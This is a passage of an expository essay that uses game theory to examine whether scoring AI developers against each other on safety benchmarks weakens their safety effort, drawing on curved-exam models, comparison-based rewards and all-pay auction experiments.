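# Relative scoring in AI safety evaluations, and whether it makes developers drop out

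## How scoring against others turns an evaluation into a game

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model tests whether the model can harm its users or society. Evaluators give the model prompts that might draw out dangerous medical advice or help with a computer attack, for example, and then convert its free-text answers into numbers that put different models on one scale. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes this as the typical design of a safety benchmark, which is a reusable set of test prompts with a standard scoring method. Safety is harder to measure than performance. An average over a representative sample is usually enough to measure how well a model does its job, but, as *NLG Evaluation* (2026) explains, safety depends on the worst case, including deliberate attacks on the system.

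Several groups have a use for evaluation results. Benchmark builders interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) wanted safety benchmarks to track progress, compare models across the industry and hold developers (the companies that build and release the models) to account. Participants who worked in industry added that safety evaluations inform consequential company decisions, though they meant evaluations other than the published benchmarks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recorded that Anthropic's safety policy promised summaries to the public and reports to government, staff and the board. Buyers may rely on scores when deciding what to purchase, and regulators when deciding whether a developer complies, even though laws and official frameworks in the European Union, the United States and China do not prescribe a particular benchmark. *The AI Evaluation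 Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of a market of AI providers, includes a regulator whose options range from publishing an evaluation summary to ordering an audit or imposing a fine.

### Fixed bars and moving bars

Once a score has consequences, someone has to set the minimum score needed to pass. Suppose three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, score 80, 72 and 58 out of 100 on a safety test. One regulator sets the minimum at 70. Another sets it at the average of the three scores, which is also 70. Cedar then does a lot of safety work and raises its score to 79, while Ash and Birch change nothing.

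| Developer | Score before | Score after | Grade, bar fixed at 70 | Grade, bar at the average (70, then 77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 80 | 80 | pass, then pass | pass, then pass |
| Birch | 72 | 72 | pass, then pass | pass, then fail |
| Cedar | 58 | 79 | fail, then pass | fail, then pass |

Birch's model is exactly as safe as it was before Cedar's improvement. If the bar is fixed, Birch's grade doesn't change, but if the bar is the average, Birch no longer passes because Cedar improved. A score or grade is absolute if it is measured against a fixed bar, and relative if it depends on how others did. AI scoring schemes include both kinds.

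With a fixed bar, Birch only has to decide how much safety work the pass is worth, but when it is scored against the average, it also has to guess what Ash and Cedar will do while they guess what Birch will do. Economists call this kind of situation a game and have a well-developed theory of it.

A little notation helps. Write x for a developer's effort, meaning whatever it spends to raise real safety: staff time, computing power, a delayed launch. Write s for its score, b for the bar, R for the reward (sales, a licence, good press) and C for the cost of effort. The developer's payoff is then

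payoff = R(s − b) − C(x).

With an absolute score, b is constant, but with a relative score it rises when the other developers' scores rise. A developer's score may also not match its effort. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the finding that evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance, sometimes because the test results are inflated. The simplest starting point is to assume that score equals effort.

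### A two-developer game

Suppose there are only two developers, Ash and Birch, and each chooses between making a safety effort (x = 1) and making none (x = 0). Each one's bar is the other's score. In this illustration, a developer loses 3 if it falls a point behind, because customers notice, gets 0 if it draws level, and gains only 1 if it leads by a point. Making the effort subtracts 2 from its payoff.

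If neither Ash nor Birch tries, both get 0. If both try, they tie and each loses 2 for the effort, so both get −2. If only Ash tries, Ash gets 1 − 2 = −1 and Birch gets −3.

A *best reply* is the choice that leaves a player best off, given what the others are doing. Ash's best reply to an idle Birch is to stay idle (0 beats −1), and its best reply to a working Birch is to work (−2 beats −3). An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own. This game has two equilibria, one with both developers idle and one with both working, because in each case neither gains by switching alone.

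A *spillover* is the effect of one player's effort on another's payoff. Here it is negative, because when Birch starts working, Ash's payoff drops from 0 to −3 if Ash is idle and from −1 to −2 if Ash is working. Efforts are *strategic complements* when others' extra effort raises a player's gain from trying harder. Ash's and Birch's efforts are complements, since working adds 1 to Ash's reward while Birch is idle but 3 once Birch is working. Efforts are *strategic substitutes* when others' extra effort lowers that gain. In the textbook case, two firms sell the same product, and extra output from one lowers the price, so the other gains less from expanding. A *supermodular game* is one in which all players' efforts are strategic complements, as they are for Ash and Birch.

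When effort can vary smoothly, the same definitions can be written with derivatives. Let u be developer i's payoff, xᵢ its own effort and xⱼ a rival's. Spillovers are negative if ∂u/∂xⱼ < 0. Efforts are complements if ∂²u/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ > 0 and substitutes if that second derivative is negative. In *Strategic complementarity in games*, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) also allow the second derivative to be zero in a supermodular game. They add a condition for players who choose several kinds of effort, which is that more of one kind must not reduce the player's marginal payoff from another. That condition could fail for a developer whose red team (the staff who attack the model to find its faults) and monitoring team draw on the same few engineers. It holds automatically when effort is a single number.

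### Two questions about a rival's effort

A rival's effort can lower a developer's payoff without lowering the developer's gain from trying harder, though the two effects are easy to confuse. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, separate them by using "spillovers" for effects on a player's payoff and "complementarity" for effects on a player's strategy. Heifetz (2012), in *Cooperation and conflict, strategic complements and substitutes*, similarly classifies games by whether players want their rivals to ease off and, separately, by whether they try harder when their rivals do.

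In an arms race, a foe's build-up can hurt a country and also give it a stronger reason to arm. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) analyses a version in which a country with arms x facing a foe with arms y receives B(x − y) − C(x), where B is the benefit of its lead and C is the cost of its arms. Suppose B rises with the lead, but by less as the lead grows. When the foe adds arms, the country's lead shrinks, so its benefit falls and one more weapon adds more benefit than before.

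In a simpler case with the same three developers, an evaluator pays each developer r for every point it scores above the average and charges it r for every point below. When Cedar gains a point, the average rises by a third of a point and Birch loses r/3. But whether Cedar scored 58 or 79, each point Birch gains still earns it 2r/3, because its own score rises by one point and the average by only a third. Cedar's gain therefore leaves Birch with less money but the same incentive to improve.

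Neither example rules out that a rival's effort can discourage a developer. Suppose we swap two numbers in the game between Ash and Birch, so that leading earns 3 and falling behind costs only 1. Birch's effort still lowers Ash's payoff in every case. But trying now adds 3 to Ash's reward when Birch is idle and only 1 when Birch works. Since effort costs 2, Ash tries only when Birch is idle. The scoring rule hasn't changed, but the reward for leading is now larger than the penalty for falling behind. Under relative scoring, a rival's effort lowers a developer's payoff, but whether it also discourages the developer from trying depends on how the rewards are set.

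Economists have found real examples of each combination. In *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, Potters and Suetens (2009) cite competition in quantities as an example of negative spillovers with substitutes, and competition in prices as an example of positive spillovers with complements. They place arms races among the complements and patent races among the substitutes. Oil exploration, another of Milgrom and Roberts's examples, combines positive spillovers with substitutes, because when one firm drills early, its neighbour gets free information and so has more reason to wait.

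### The lowest and the highest equilibrium

When efforts are complements, the game is supermodular. Milgrom and Roberts prove that every supermodular game has a lowest equilibrium, in which each player exerts the least effort they exert in any equilibrium, and a highest one, in which each exerts the most. The two may be the same.

If every developer starts at the greatest effort it could possibly make and then adjusts to its best reply (the largest, if several tie), efforts can only fall or stay where they are. Because efforts are complements, a cut by rivals never gives a developer reason to raise its own effort, so efforts don't rise in later rounds either, and the process settles at the highest equilibrium. A similar process that moves upwards from zero effort settles at the lowest. Milgrom and Roberts also show that rational players will discard any effort outside these two limits, and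 that a wide class of learning processes ends up between them. These results don't require payoffs to be smooth or single-peaked, which is useful for grading schemes, where payoffs often have a kink at the bar.

The limits can be too far apart to be informative. In the original version of the game between Ash and Birch, no effort and full effort are both equilibria, so the theorem rules out nothing. Complements also don't guarantee more than one equilibrium. Cooper and John show that identical players can have several symmetric equilibria only if the best reply somewhere rises at least one-for-one with everyone else's effort. In the arms race with smoothly variable arms and ever-steeper costs, the best reply always rises by less than that. If a country matched every weapon its foe added, the next weapon would be worth the same as before but cost more to build, so the country matches only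 part of the increase. The only symmetric equilibrium is therefore where C′(x) = B′(0). Ash and Birch have two because each can choose only no effort or full effort.

When a game with negative spillovers has several equilibria, all players prefer the one with the lowest effort, as Ash and Birch prefer 0 to −2. Milgrom and Roberts proved this result too. Suppose the players are at the lower of two equilibria. If Ash alone raised its effort to its level in the higher one, it would not gain, because its lower effort was already a best reply. If everyone else then raised their effort too, Ash's payoff would fall or at best stay the same, because others' effort lowers it. So Ash cannot do better in the higher equilibrium, and the same reasoning applies to every other player. An exam graded on a curve has this structure. Garivaltis (2021), in *Grade Inflation and Stunted Effort in a Curved Economics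 Course*, proves that its lowest-effort equilibrium is the best one for every student.

Cooper and John note that, with negative spillovers, all the players would be better off at some common level of effort below even the lowest symmetric equilibrium. In the arms race, two equally armed countries have no lead over each other at any level of arms, so whatever they both spend is pure cost. But they cannot stay at a lower level, because each would gain by arming a little more.

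"Best for all players" covers only those whose payoffs are in the game. People who use an AI model, or who might suffer from somebody else's use of it, aren't competing for a grade, but they gain when developers work harder on safety. Milgrom and Roberts's theorem extends to them if we count the public as an extra player who makes no choices and whose payoff rises with every developer's effort. The theorem covers games in which others' choices help some players and hurt the rest, and in these games the two groups rank the equilibria in opposite orders. The equilibrium with the highest effort is therefore best for the public and worst for the developers. In price competition, the split is reversed. Firms selling similar products all prefer the equilibrium with the highest prices, and their customers, who are outside the game, pay those prices.

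The public's preference for the highest equilibrium assumes that effort improves safety. If developers spend the money on looking good in the test, the public has no reason to want them to spend more.

Experiments can test whether players act on their shared interest in low effort. Potters and Suetens had fixed pairs of subjects play a simple game repeatedly, in versions that crossed positive and negative spillovers with complements and substitutes and kept the main payoffs equal. In the versions with negative spillovers, each player picked a number from 0 to 28. The equilibrium was 14, and the pair's joint payoff was highest when both chose about 2.5. Pairs cooperated significantly more, on average, when choices were complements than when they were substitutes. Cooperation is easier for two people who meet the same partner every round than it would be for a whole industry. Still, players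 in a game with negative spillovers cooperate by choosing less effort, so cooperation between developers on a relative safety score would mean less safety work.

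## The exam curved to a class average

Garivaltis analyses a game that his own economics students played for eight semesters. To protect his teaching evaluations, he announces a target m for the average exam score. If the class average falls short of m, he gives every student the same number of free points to raise the average to m. Otherwise he adds nothing. He never takes points away, and the free points can raise a grade above 100%.

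Suppose three students score 80, 72 and 58 and the target is 75. Their average is 70, so each gets five extra points and the grades are 85, 77 and 63. If the third student had scored 79 instead, the average would have been 77 and nobody would have got extra points. The other two would have got 80 and 72, five points less for the same answers. So the grades are relative when the average is below the target and absolute otherwise.

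In the model, effort x runs from 0 to 1 and equals the exam score, so a student who makes 80% effort scores 80%. Write x̄ for the class average. Student i's grade is then

Gᵢ = xᵢ + max(m − x̄, 0).

When there is a curve, the same grade can be written in terms of X, the average effort of the other n − 1 students:

Gᵢ = m + ((n − 1)/n)(xᵢ − X).

In a class of n students, a student who gains a point on the exam raises the class average by 1/n of a point, and everyone's curve shrinks by that much. In a class of two, one student has to gain two points to lower the curve by a point. It takes nine points in a class of nine, where that student still comes out eight points ahead, and 50 points in a class of 50.

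### How hard a student works

Students in the model care about their grade and their leisure, which is whatever part of their time they don't spend on effort. Their utility is

U = Gᵃ(1 − x)¹⁻ᵃ,

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the student cares about the grade. Without a curve, the grade is simply x. A little more effort then raises the logarithm of utility at the rate a/x through the grade and lowers it at the rate (1 − a)/(1 − x) through lost leisure. The two rates are equal when x = a, so a student with a = 0.75 makes 75% effort and scores 75%.

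Garivaltis calls *a* the student's ability because it is the score the student would get on an ordinary exam. But all students in the model learn equally fast, and he acknowledges that a "weak" student is one who minds studying more.

With a curve, the grade G is higher than x, and a point of extra effort adds only (n − 1)/n of a point to it. Balancing the gain against the lost leisure now gives

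x = a − (1 − a)(nm/(n − 1) − X).

The curve lowers effort in two ways. A student who eases off recovers part of the lost score, because the class average falls too. The student recovers half the loss in a class of two and a ninth in a class of nine. The points the curve adds also make each further point less valuable to the student, just as a person with a private income may choose to work fewer hours. In a large class the student recovers almost none of the loss, but the added points still discourage study.

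In a class of one, the refund is complete, so any score below the target earns exactly the target. If the target is 70%, a student of ability 75% does no work and gets 70%. The student goes back to 75% effort only if the professor sets the target below about 47%.

In larger classes, a student has to compare the best outcome available with a curve against working at a without one. The choice depends on how hard the others work. Garivaltis finds the switching point J as the root of an equation, which simplifies to J = 1 + nm/(n − 1) − (n/(n − 1))ᵃ. The complete best reply, for two or more students, is:

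| Others' average effort X | Student's best reply |
|---|---|
| Above J | a (full effort, no curve) |
| Below J but above nm/(n − 1) − a/(1 − a) | a − (1 − a)(nm/(n − 1) − X) (reduced effort, with a curve) |
| At or below nm/(n − 1) − a/(1 − a) | 0 (the student doesn't turn up) |

At exactly J, the student is equally happy with full effort and reduced effort. Full effort is a, the amount the student would put in for an ordinary exam. No student gains by doing more than a, because the curve only weakens the reasons to study.

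### Why classmates' effort both hurts and motivates

When classmates study harder, the curve shrinks and the student's grade falls, which is a negative spillover. But the fall in the grade also makes the next point more valuable, so the student's best reply is to study more. Efforts are therefore strategic complements. Below the target, the second derivative that tests for this is

∂² log U/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = aᵢ(n − 1)/(n²Gᵢ²),

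which is positive. Taking logarithms doesn't affect the result, because the effort that maximises log U also maximises U. Above the target the derivative is zero, since classmates then have no influence on the grade.

The derivative doesn't exist at the target, where the curve stops applying, so Garivaltis uses finite steps. He shows that the gain in log utility from a fixed amount of extra effort by one student never shrinks as the others' average rises, even if the class average passes the target. This makes the game supermodular, and the general theory of such games guarantees a lowest and a highest equilibrium.

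Students' efforts in the exam are complements because of the assumption that a point is worth more to a student whose grade is lower. A moving bar is not enough by itself, since efforts were not complements when an evaluator paid a fixed amount for each point above the average. Efforts also may not be complements if students care only about passing, because a rival's effort can then push the pass mark out of reach.

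### Two students, two equilibria

Garivaltis considers two students, both of ability 75%, with a target average of 70%. If both make 75% effort, their average is above the target, so there is no curve. Each scores 75% and gets a utility of 0.75^0.75 × 0.25^0.25 = 0.57.

With a curve, each student's best reply is 0.4 + 0.25X, where X is now the other student's effort. Both students are making their best reply when each makes 0.4/0.75 = 53.3% effort. The curve then adds 16.7 points to each grade, which gives each student a grade of 70% and a utility of 0.633.

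Both outcomes are equilibria. If both students are working at 75% and one eases off, that student's best option is to drop to 58.75%. This lowers the average to 66.9% and produces a curve of about three points, but the student's grade still falls to 61.9%, and their utility falls from 0.570 to 0.559. In the other equilibrium, a student who goes back to 75% effort gets a grade of 80.8%, but the lost leisure lowers their utility from 0.633 to 0.603.

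Both students prefer the low-effort equilibrium, where their grades are five points lower but their effort is almost 22 points lower. They would be even better off if neither studied, since each would get 70% with no effort, for a utility of 0.765. But that outcome isn't stable without an agreement, because a student whose classmate doesn't study does best by putting in 40% effort, which earns a grade of 90% and a utility of 0.813.

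There is no equilibrium in which one of these students works at full effort and the other coasts. Vives and Vravosinos note that when the players in a supermodular game are interchangeable, they all make the same choice in the lowest equilibrium, and likewise in the highest. The game between these students has no other equilibria.

### How many equilibria one class can have

Garivaltis sorts the possible equilibria into n + 2 types. In one type, everybody makes full effort and there is no curve. In another, there is a curve and everybody studies at least a little. In the remaining n types, the weakest student stays away, or the weakest two, and so on up to the whole class. He says a class may have from one to n + 2 equilibria, but his formulas never allow more than two.

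A class has at most one equilibrium with a curve, however many students stay away in it, and may have the full-effort equilibrium as well. When there is a curve, a student responds to each extra point in the others' average with only 1 − a points of extra effort, or with none if the student is staying away. If a class had two different equilibria with a curve, some student's effort would differ the most between them, by an amount d. The others' average would differ by at most d, so this student's best reply would differ by at most (1 − a)d. That is less than d, which is a contradiction because the student's effort in each equilibrium is their best reply.

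This makes one of the paper's main results much less important. Garivaltis proves that every student has a higher grade and more leisure in an equilibrium with more no-shows than in one with fewer. But two such equilibria can never exist in the same class, so a class can only choose between one curved equilibrium and full effort.

A student's best reply rises by more than one-for-one with the others' effort only at the switching point J, where a tiny increase in the others' effort makes the student jump from reduced to full effort. Without that jump, no class could have a second equilibrium. In the two-student example, J is 71.8% and the jump is from 58% to 75%.

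The jump exists because of the refund, and the refund shrinks as the class grows. For a student of ability 75%, the jump is 17 points in a class of two, 2.3 points in a class of nine and 0.4 points in a class of 50. The second equilibrium can disappear long before the class is large. If every student has ability 75% and the target is 70%, the formulas give the following results:

| Students in the class | Effort in the curved equilibrium | Utility in the curved equilibrium | Utility at full effort |
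|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.3% | 0.633 | 0.570 |
| 3 | 65.0% | 0.589 | 0.570 |
| 4 | 68.9% | 0.572 | 0.570 |
| 5 or more | no such equilibrium | – | 0.570 |

The curved equilibrium still exists with three or four students, but it offers less with each added student. With five, full effort is the only equilibrium.

Larger classes can also have two equilibria, but at other abilities and only within a narrow range. With two identical students and a target of 70%, both equilibria exist if the students' ability is between about 73.5% and 80.3%. With nine students, the range is about 70.1% to 72.3%. In the limit of a very large class, the jump vanishes, the slope is below one everywhere, and there is exactly one equilibrium. That equilibrium is the full-effort one if the average ability is at least m, and a curved one otherwise.

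### Effort in a large class

The curve still lowers effort in a large class whose average ability is below the target, even though such a class doesn't have two equilibria. Garivaltis shows that if nobody stays away, every student's leisure and grade rise by the same factor, which is m divided by an index of the class's ability based on a harmonic mean. As the class grows, the index approaches the ordinary average, so the factor approaches m divided by average ability.

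He illustrates it with a target of 80% and a class ability of 70%. The factor is then 80/70, so all students have 14% more leisure and 14% higher grades than they would without a curve. A student of ability 90% cuts effort only from 90% to 88.6% and gets a grade of 103%. A student of ability 70% cuts effort from 70% to 65.7% and gets 80%. At an ability of 50%, effort falls to 42.9%. The weaker students cut back most because the 14% increase applies to a larger initial amount of leisure.

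All the students get the same 14.3 free points, but the gap between their exam scores widens because the strong students keep working and the weak ones ease off. The curve also widens the gap between their final grades, by the same factor of 80/70.

A more generous target lowers effort further, partly because students respond to each other's cuts in effort. Suppose all students in a large class have ability 70% and the professor raises the target by one point. If only one student reacted, that student would cut effort by 0.3 points. But everyone cuts back, which makes the curve more generous, so everyone cuts back again, and the total reduction is 0.43 points each. *Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Vives, 2007) describes this kind of multiplier as a general feature of games with strategic complements. When each player responds to the others in the same direction, the full effect of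 a change is larger than its direct effect.

The multiplier can also raise effort. If some students start to care more about their grades, they study more, which shrinks the curve and leads the rest of the class to study more. Garivaltis proves that raising any student's ability never lowers anybody's effort in either the lowest or the highest equilibrium.

### When the weakest students stay away

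A student makes no effort at all if

X ≤ nm/(n − 1) − a/(1 − a).

The condition for not studying is easier to meet when the others' average effort is low, when the target is high, and when the student cares little about the grade. With a high target and classmates who barely study, the curve adds so many points that a student who does nothing still gets a decent grade. That student chooses not to study because a better grade isn't worth the lost leisure, not because the standard has risen out of reach.

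Most students never meet the condition. In a large class, a student whose ability is above m/(1 + m) studies at least a little, whatever the others do. With a target of 75%, the cutoff is 42.9%, and Garivaltis notes that this protects everybody who would earn a D or better. Small classes have a higher cutoff because the refund is larger. With 18 students and the same target, the cutoff is about 44%.

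To show what no-shows would look like, he constructs a class of ten students with an average ability of 52.7% and sets the target at 85%. He describes the example as highly exaggerated and the curve as "outlandishly generous". The three weakest students don't turn up. His formulas give these efforts and grades for the whole class:

| Ability | Effort | Grade after the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0 | 66.5% |
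| 39% | 0 | 66.5% |
| 42% | 0 | 66.5% |
| 45% | 4.1% | 70.6% |
| 50% | 12.4% | 78.9% |
| 51% | 14.0% | 80.5% |
| 55% | 20.7% | 87.2% |
| 62% | 32.6% | 99.0% |
| 65% | 37.7% | 104.2% |
| 80% | 63.8% | 130.3% |

The average effort is 18.5%, so the curve adds 66.5 points to everyone's score. The whole class works less than on an ordinary exam, and the no-shows are the extreme case. Even the strongest student's effort falls by 16 points, and the fourth-weakest student does almost nothing.

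The third-weakest student stays away as long as the other nine average 22.0% effort or less, and in equilibrium they average 20.6%. If the strongest student raises effort from 63.8% to a little over 77%, the average passes 22.0%, and the third-weakest student does best by studying a little. The other two absent students would start studying only if their classmates' average passed 30.5% for one and 33.2% for the other. If everyone else worked as hard as they would without a curve, even the weakest student would turn up and make 13% effort.

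A harder-working rival therefore brings no-shows back rather than driving weak students out. The rival's effort lowers the weak students' scores, and that loss makes them start studying.

The generous target matters just as much. If the professor lowered it to 55%, nobody in this class would stay away, even if all their classmates were idle.

Garivaltis writes that which equilibrium occurs will depend on how well the students coordinate. That is true of the two-student class, which has two equilibria, but the ten-student class has only one, so rational students can work out what will happen. Each can first rule out any effort above a. Once everybody has done that, each can see that the others' average will be limited, which rules out more of the high efforts, and so on. The highest effort that could make sense for the weakest student is 38% in the first round, 13% in the second, and zero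 after a few more. The three students can therefore each decide to stay away without an agreement, as long as they have a good idea of their classmates' abilities.

The same can happen to a whole class. If two students both have ability 55% and the target is 70%, neither has any reason to study, whatever the other does within the range that makes sense. Both get 70% for an empty paper. This looks like a joint boycott, but a boycott requires students to hold back even though each would gain by studying, and neither of these two would gain.

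### What counts as not turning up

In the model, missing the exam is the same as handing in a blank paper. The absent student scores zero, the zero counts toward the class average, and the student still gets the free points that everyone else gets.

If the professor averaged only the seven students who took the exam, and they worked as hard as before, their average would be 26.5% rather than 18.5%, and the curve would shrink by eight points. If he also gave absent students no free points, their grade would be zero. Their utility would be zero too, because the formula multiplies the grade by leisure, so nobody would stay away. But students could still come in, write nothing and collect the curve, so requiring attendance would not make anybody study.

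The model also assumes that score exactly equals effort and that everyone knows the target in advance. No student is lucky, has an off day, or finds a way to raise the score without learning the material. In a real class, a student has to guess how hard the others will work and can't be sure what score a week of study will bring. The switching point in the small-class examples is sensitive to this uncertainty, because a student has to know whether one more hour of work will cancel the curve.

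### Evidence from real classes

Garivaltis offers almost no evidence that students behave as the model predicts. In a footnote, he says he has seen equilibria with one or two no-shows "a couple of times" in his own classes. He reports no attendance figures and makes no comparison with uncurved classes, so the absences could have had other causes. He also gives no data on how much his students studied.

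Linn studied effort more directly in *Test Score Compensation, Moral Hazard, and Student Reaction to High-Scorer Disincentives*, using introductory economics classes at Concord University, where the average exam score was usually below a C. The curve raised the average to a C but kept the best score at or below 100%, so it gave the strongest students less reason to work than giving everyone the same number of free points would have. Macroeconomics students appear to have expected the top scorers to respond to this weaker incentive, and adjusted their own effort accordingly. There was little sign of any such effect in microeconomics.

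Linn's follow-up, *Response of Economics Principles Students to a Change in High-Scorer Disincentives*, raised the maximum to 110% halfway through the study. Again the macroeconomics students reacted to changes in the top scorers' behaviour and the microeconomics students did not. Linn attributes the difference to the macroeconomics students disliking effort more. In the exam model, that would mean a lower value of *a* and so a steeper best reply, which fits the result. But the explanation came after the result, and a capped curve works differently from giving everyone the same free points.

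The clearest evidence that generous grades reduce effort comes from the University of California, San Diego. *Real Costs of Nominal Grade Inflation?* used course evaluations from 12 quarters to compare classes in the same course taught by the same instructor. Average study time was about 50% lower in classes where the average expected grade was an A than in those where it was a C. Study time depended more on the average grade the rest of the class expected than on the student's own expected grade.

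This agrees with the prediction that a higher target lowers effort throughout the class. The link to others' grades also suggests that students respond to their class as a whole, not only to their own prospects. But the study compares generous classes with strict ones, and a professor can be generous on a fixed scale as well as on a curve. So the study can't show whether students work harder because their classmates do, which is the effect that brings no-shows back in the model.

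## When a rival's extra effort discourages others

Students in Garivaltis's model work harder when their classmates do, because a point is worth more to a student whose grade has fallen. Other rewards don't have this effect, and some make people work less when their rivals work more. Clark and Oswald (1998) worked out the general rule in *Comparison-concave utility and following behaviour in social and economic settings*. They were studying social status, to explain why people who enjoy outdoing their neighbours often copy them, but the same mathematics covers any reward that depends on the gap between one player and the rest.

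### Rewards for the gap to the average

Let x be a developer's effort and X the average effort of its rivals, and assume again that score equals effort. The developer receives v(x − X) for the gap and pays C(x) for the effort. It keeps adding effort until one more point brings in only as much as it costs:

v′(x − X) = C′(x).

If X changes, the best reply changes at the rate

dx/dX = v″/(v″ − C″).

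The denominator is negative at a maximum, so the sign depends only on v″, the curvature of the reward. If returns to the gap are diminishing (v″ < 0), the developer works harder when its rivals do, so efforts are complements. If the reward is linear (v″ = 0), rivals' effort doesn't affect its own. If returns are increasing (v″ > 0), it works less when they work more, so efforts are substitutes.

Suppose Birch's costs are x²/2, so that the tenth point of effort costs about 10, and that the next point is worth exactly 10 to Birch when it is level with its rivals. The three shapes then give the following results when the rivals' average rises from 10 to 14:

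| Returns to the gap | Value of Birch's next point | Effort at X = 10 | Effort at X = 14 | Birch's loss of payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | 10 − gap | 10 | 12 | 44 |
| Constant | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Increasing | 10 + gap/2 | 10 | 6 | 32 |

The rivals' four extra points hurt Birch in every row, whatever happens to its own effort.

Returns would be diminishing if customers avoided any developer that was clearly worse than average but cared little about who was best. Increasing returns are more likely if most of the business goes to whoever is well ahead. A developer that has fallen behind then gains little from closing part of the gap.

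Clark and Oswald's equation also includes a benefit from x that doesn't depend on anyone else, but this doesn't change the sign of the response. Even if a developer cared mainly about how safe its model is in absolute terms and only slightly about its standing, the curvature of its concern for standing would still determine which way it reacts to rivals.

The rule changes if the reward depends on a ratio, as it would if an evaluator published each score as a percentage of the industry average. When rivals average 50, one more point raises Birch's ratio by 2 percentage points. When they average 60, it raises the ratio by only 1.7. A rival's extra effort therefore encourages Birch only if diminishing returns are strong enough to outweigh this loss. Clark and Oswald show that the dividing line is a logarithmic reward. If x is Birch's score and X is the average, log(x/X) equals log x − log X,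 so an extra point is worth 1/x whatever the rivals do. If the reward curves less than a logarithm, as the square root of the ratio does, a rival's extra effort discourages Birch even though returns diminish.

### A pass mark and a noisy score

Many rewards are all-or-nothing, such as a contract that a developer gets only if it passes. If scores depended only on effort, a developer would either do just enough to pass or not try. But scores also depend on luck, including which prompts are chosen and how graders judge the answers.

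Suppose the score is x plus a random error with a normal distribution, a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The prize for reaching the bar b is R, and each point of effort costs c. The expected payoff is

RΦ((x − b)/σ) − cx,

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. One more point of effort therefore adds

m = (R/σ)φ((x − b)/σ)

to the expected reward, where φ is the familiar bell curve. An extra point is worth most when x is right at the bar, because luck is then most likely to leave the developer just short. It is worth little to a developer that is almost sure to pass or almost sure to fail.

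Now let a rival's effort push up the bar. The value of an extra point changes at the rate

∂m/∂b = (R/σ²) × ((x − b)/σ) × φ((x − b)/σ),

which is positive if x is above b and negative if it is below. A developer that is ahead finds the bar coming towards it, so its next point becomes more valuable. For a developer that is behind, the bar moves further away and the next point is worth less. The chance of passing is an S-shaped curve, with increasing returns below the bar and diminishing returns above it, so Clark and Oswald's two opposite cases occur in one reward.

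Suppose the prize is 100, each point costs 3, the standard deviation is 10 and the laggard's score starts at 0. An extra point is worth more than 3 only when the laggard's score is within about 7.5 points of the bar on either side. If the laggard tries at all, it should therefore aim 7.5 points above the bar, where it has a 77% chance of passing. The alternative is to make no effort and hope for a lucky score.

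| Bar | Best effort, if it tries | Payoff from trying | Payoff from no effort | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 6.7 | try |
| 16.7 | 24.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 | either |
| 20 | 27.5 | −5.2 | 2.3 | no effort |

With the bar at 15, the first point of effort costs 3 and raises the expected reward by only 1.3. The laggard loses a total of 6.5 before it is close enough to the bar for another point to add more reward than it costs, then gains 9.7 over the next 15 points. Raising the bar to 20 leaves the gain at 9.7 but increases the initial loss to 17.1, so the laggard's best effort falls from about 22.5 to zero.

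As the bar rises from 15 to 16.7, the laggard's effort rises with it point for point, because a laggard that has decided to try aims to finish above the bar. Just past 16.7, it stops trying altogether. A small improvement by a rival can therefore make a weak developer work harder, while a larger improvement would make it give up. Giving up here means that the developer stops trying, although the evaluator still scores it.

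Raising the bar from 15 to 20 makes the laggard give up but triples the leader's effort. A leader that already has 20 points from earlier work adds 2.5 when the bar is 15 and 7.5 when it is 20.

Since a higher bar can lower the optimal effort, efforts aren't always complements in this game, and the theorems about a lowest and a highest equilibrium no longer apply. A rival's effort discourages the laggard by taking away its realistic chance of the prize, whereas in the curved exam, harder-working classmates bring absent students back.

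A more accurate test would encourage this laggard. If the standard deviation were 5 instead of 10, it would put in 27 points of effort with the bar at 20 and wouldn't give up until the bar passed 23.6. If luck played no part in the score, it would keep trying up to a bar of 33.3, where passing would cost as much as the prize is worth. Above a standard deviation of 13.3, a point of effort is never worth the 3 it costs, so developers make no effort, wherever they start.

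### Prizes for a fixed share of players

So far we have assumed that the bar moves by a given amount. In a real contest, the bar's height depends on what every player decides, including the players it discourages. For example, under a strict grading curve, the teacher gives high grades to a fixed share of the class, such as the top half, rather than adding points to reach a target average.

Andreoni and Brownback (2017), in *All pay auctions and group size*, treat such a curve as an auction in which everyone pays their bid, even if they lose. The bid stands for effort, which a student can't get back after a bad grade. Each player has a private value for the prize, and a high value stands for high ability. Players know the range of possible values but not what their opponents' values are.

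Suppose values are spread evenly between $0 and $20 and half of the players win. In a very large group, the median player's value is almost certainly close to $10. If the winners were bidding only $8, players with values of $9 would outbid them, so competition pushes the winning bid up to $10. Players with lower values would lose money at that price, so they bid nothing, while those with higher values bid just $10.

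A small group is less predictable. With only two players and one prize, even a weak player may meet someone weaker. Andreoni and Brownback's formulas give these predictions for two players competing for one prize and 20 players competing for ten:

| Player's value | Chance of winning, 2 players | Bid, 2 players | Chance of winning, 20 players | Bid, 20 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 20% | $0.40 | 0.2% | $0.01 |
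| $10 | 50% | $2.50 | 50% | $4.12 |
| $16 | 80% | $6.40 | 99.8% | $9.97 |

The larger group discourages the weak player and motivates the strong one. Uncertainty about the bar keeps the weak player in the contest, although luck in the score made the laggard in the earlier example quit sooner. In that example, the laggard could reach the bar with an effort worth making, and luck made the reward for reaching it less certain. In the large contest, the stronger players have already raised the bar beyond the effort that weaker players are willing to make, so the weaker players' only hope is that the bar turns out lower than usual.

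Andreoni and Brownback tested these predictions on 60 students at the University of California, San Diego, in three sessions of 20. In each of 15 rounds, a computer gave every student a new value between 1 cent and $20. The student then made two bids with that value, one against a random opponent and one against everyone else in the session. Comparing the two bids removes any effect of the student's general caution or competitiveness. Each student received $20 for taking part, plus or minus the result of one randomly chosen auction.

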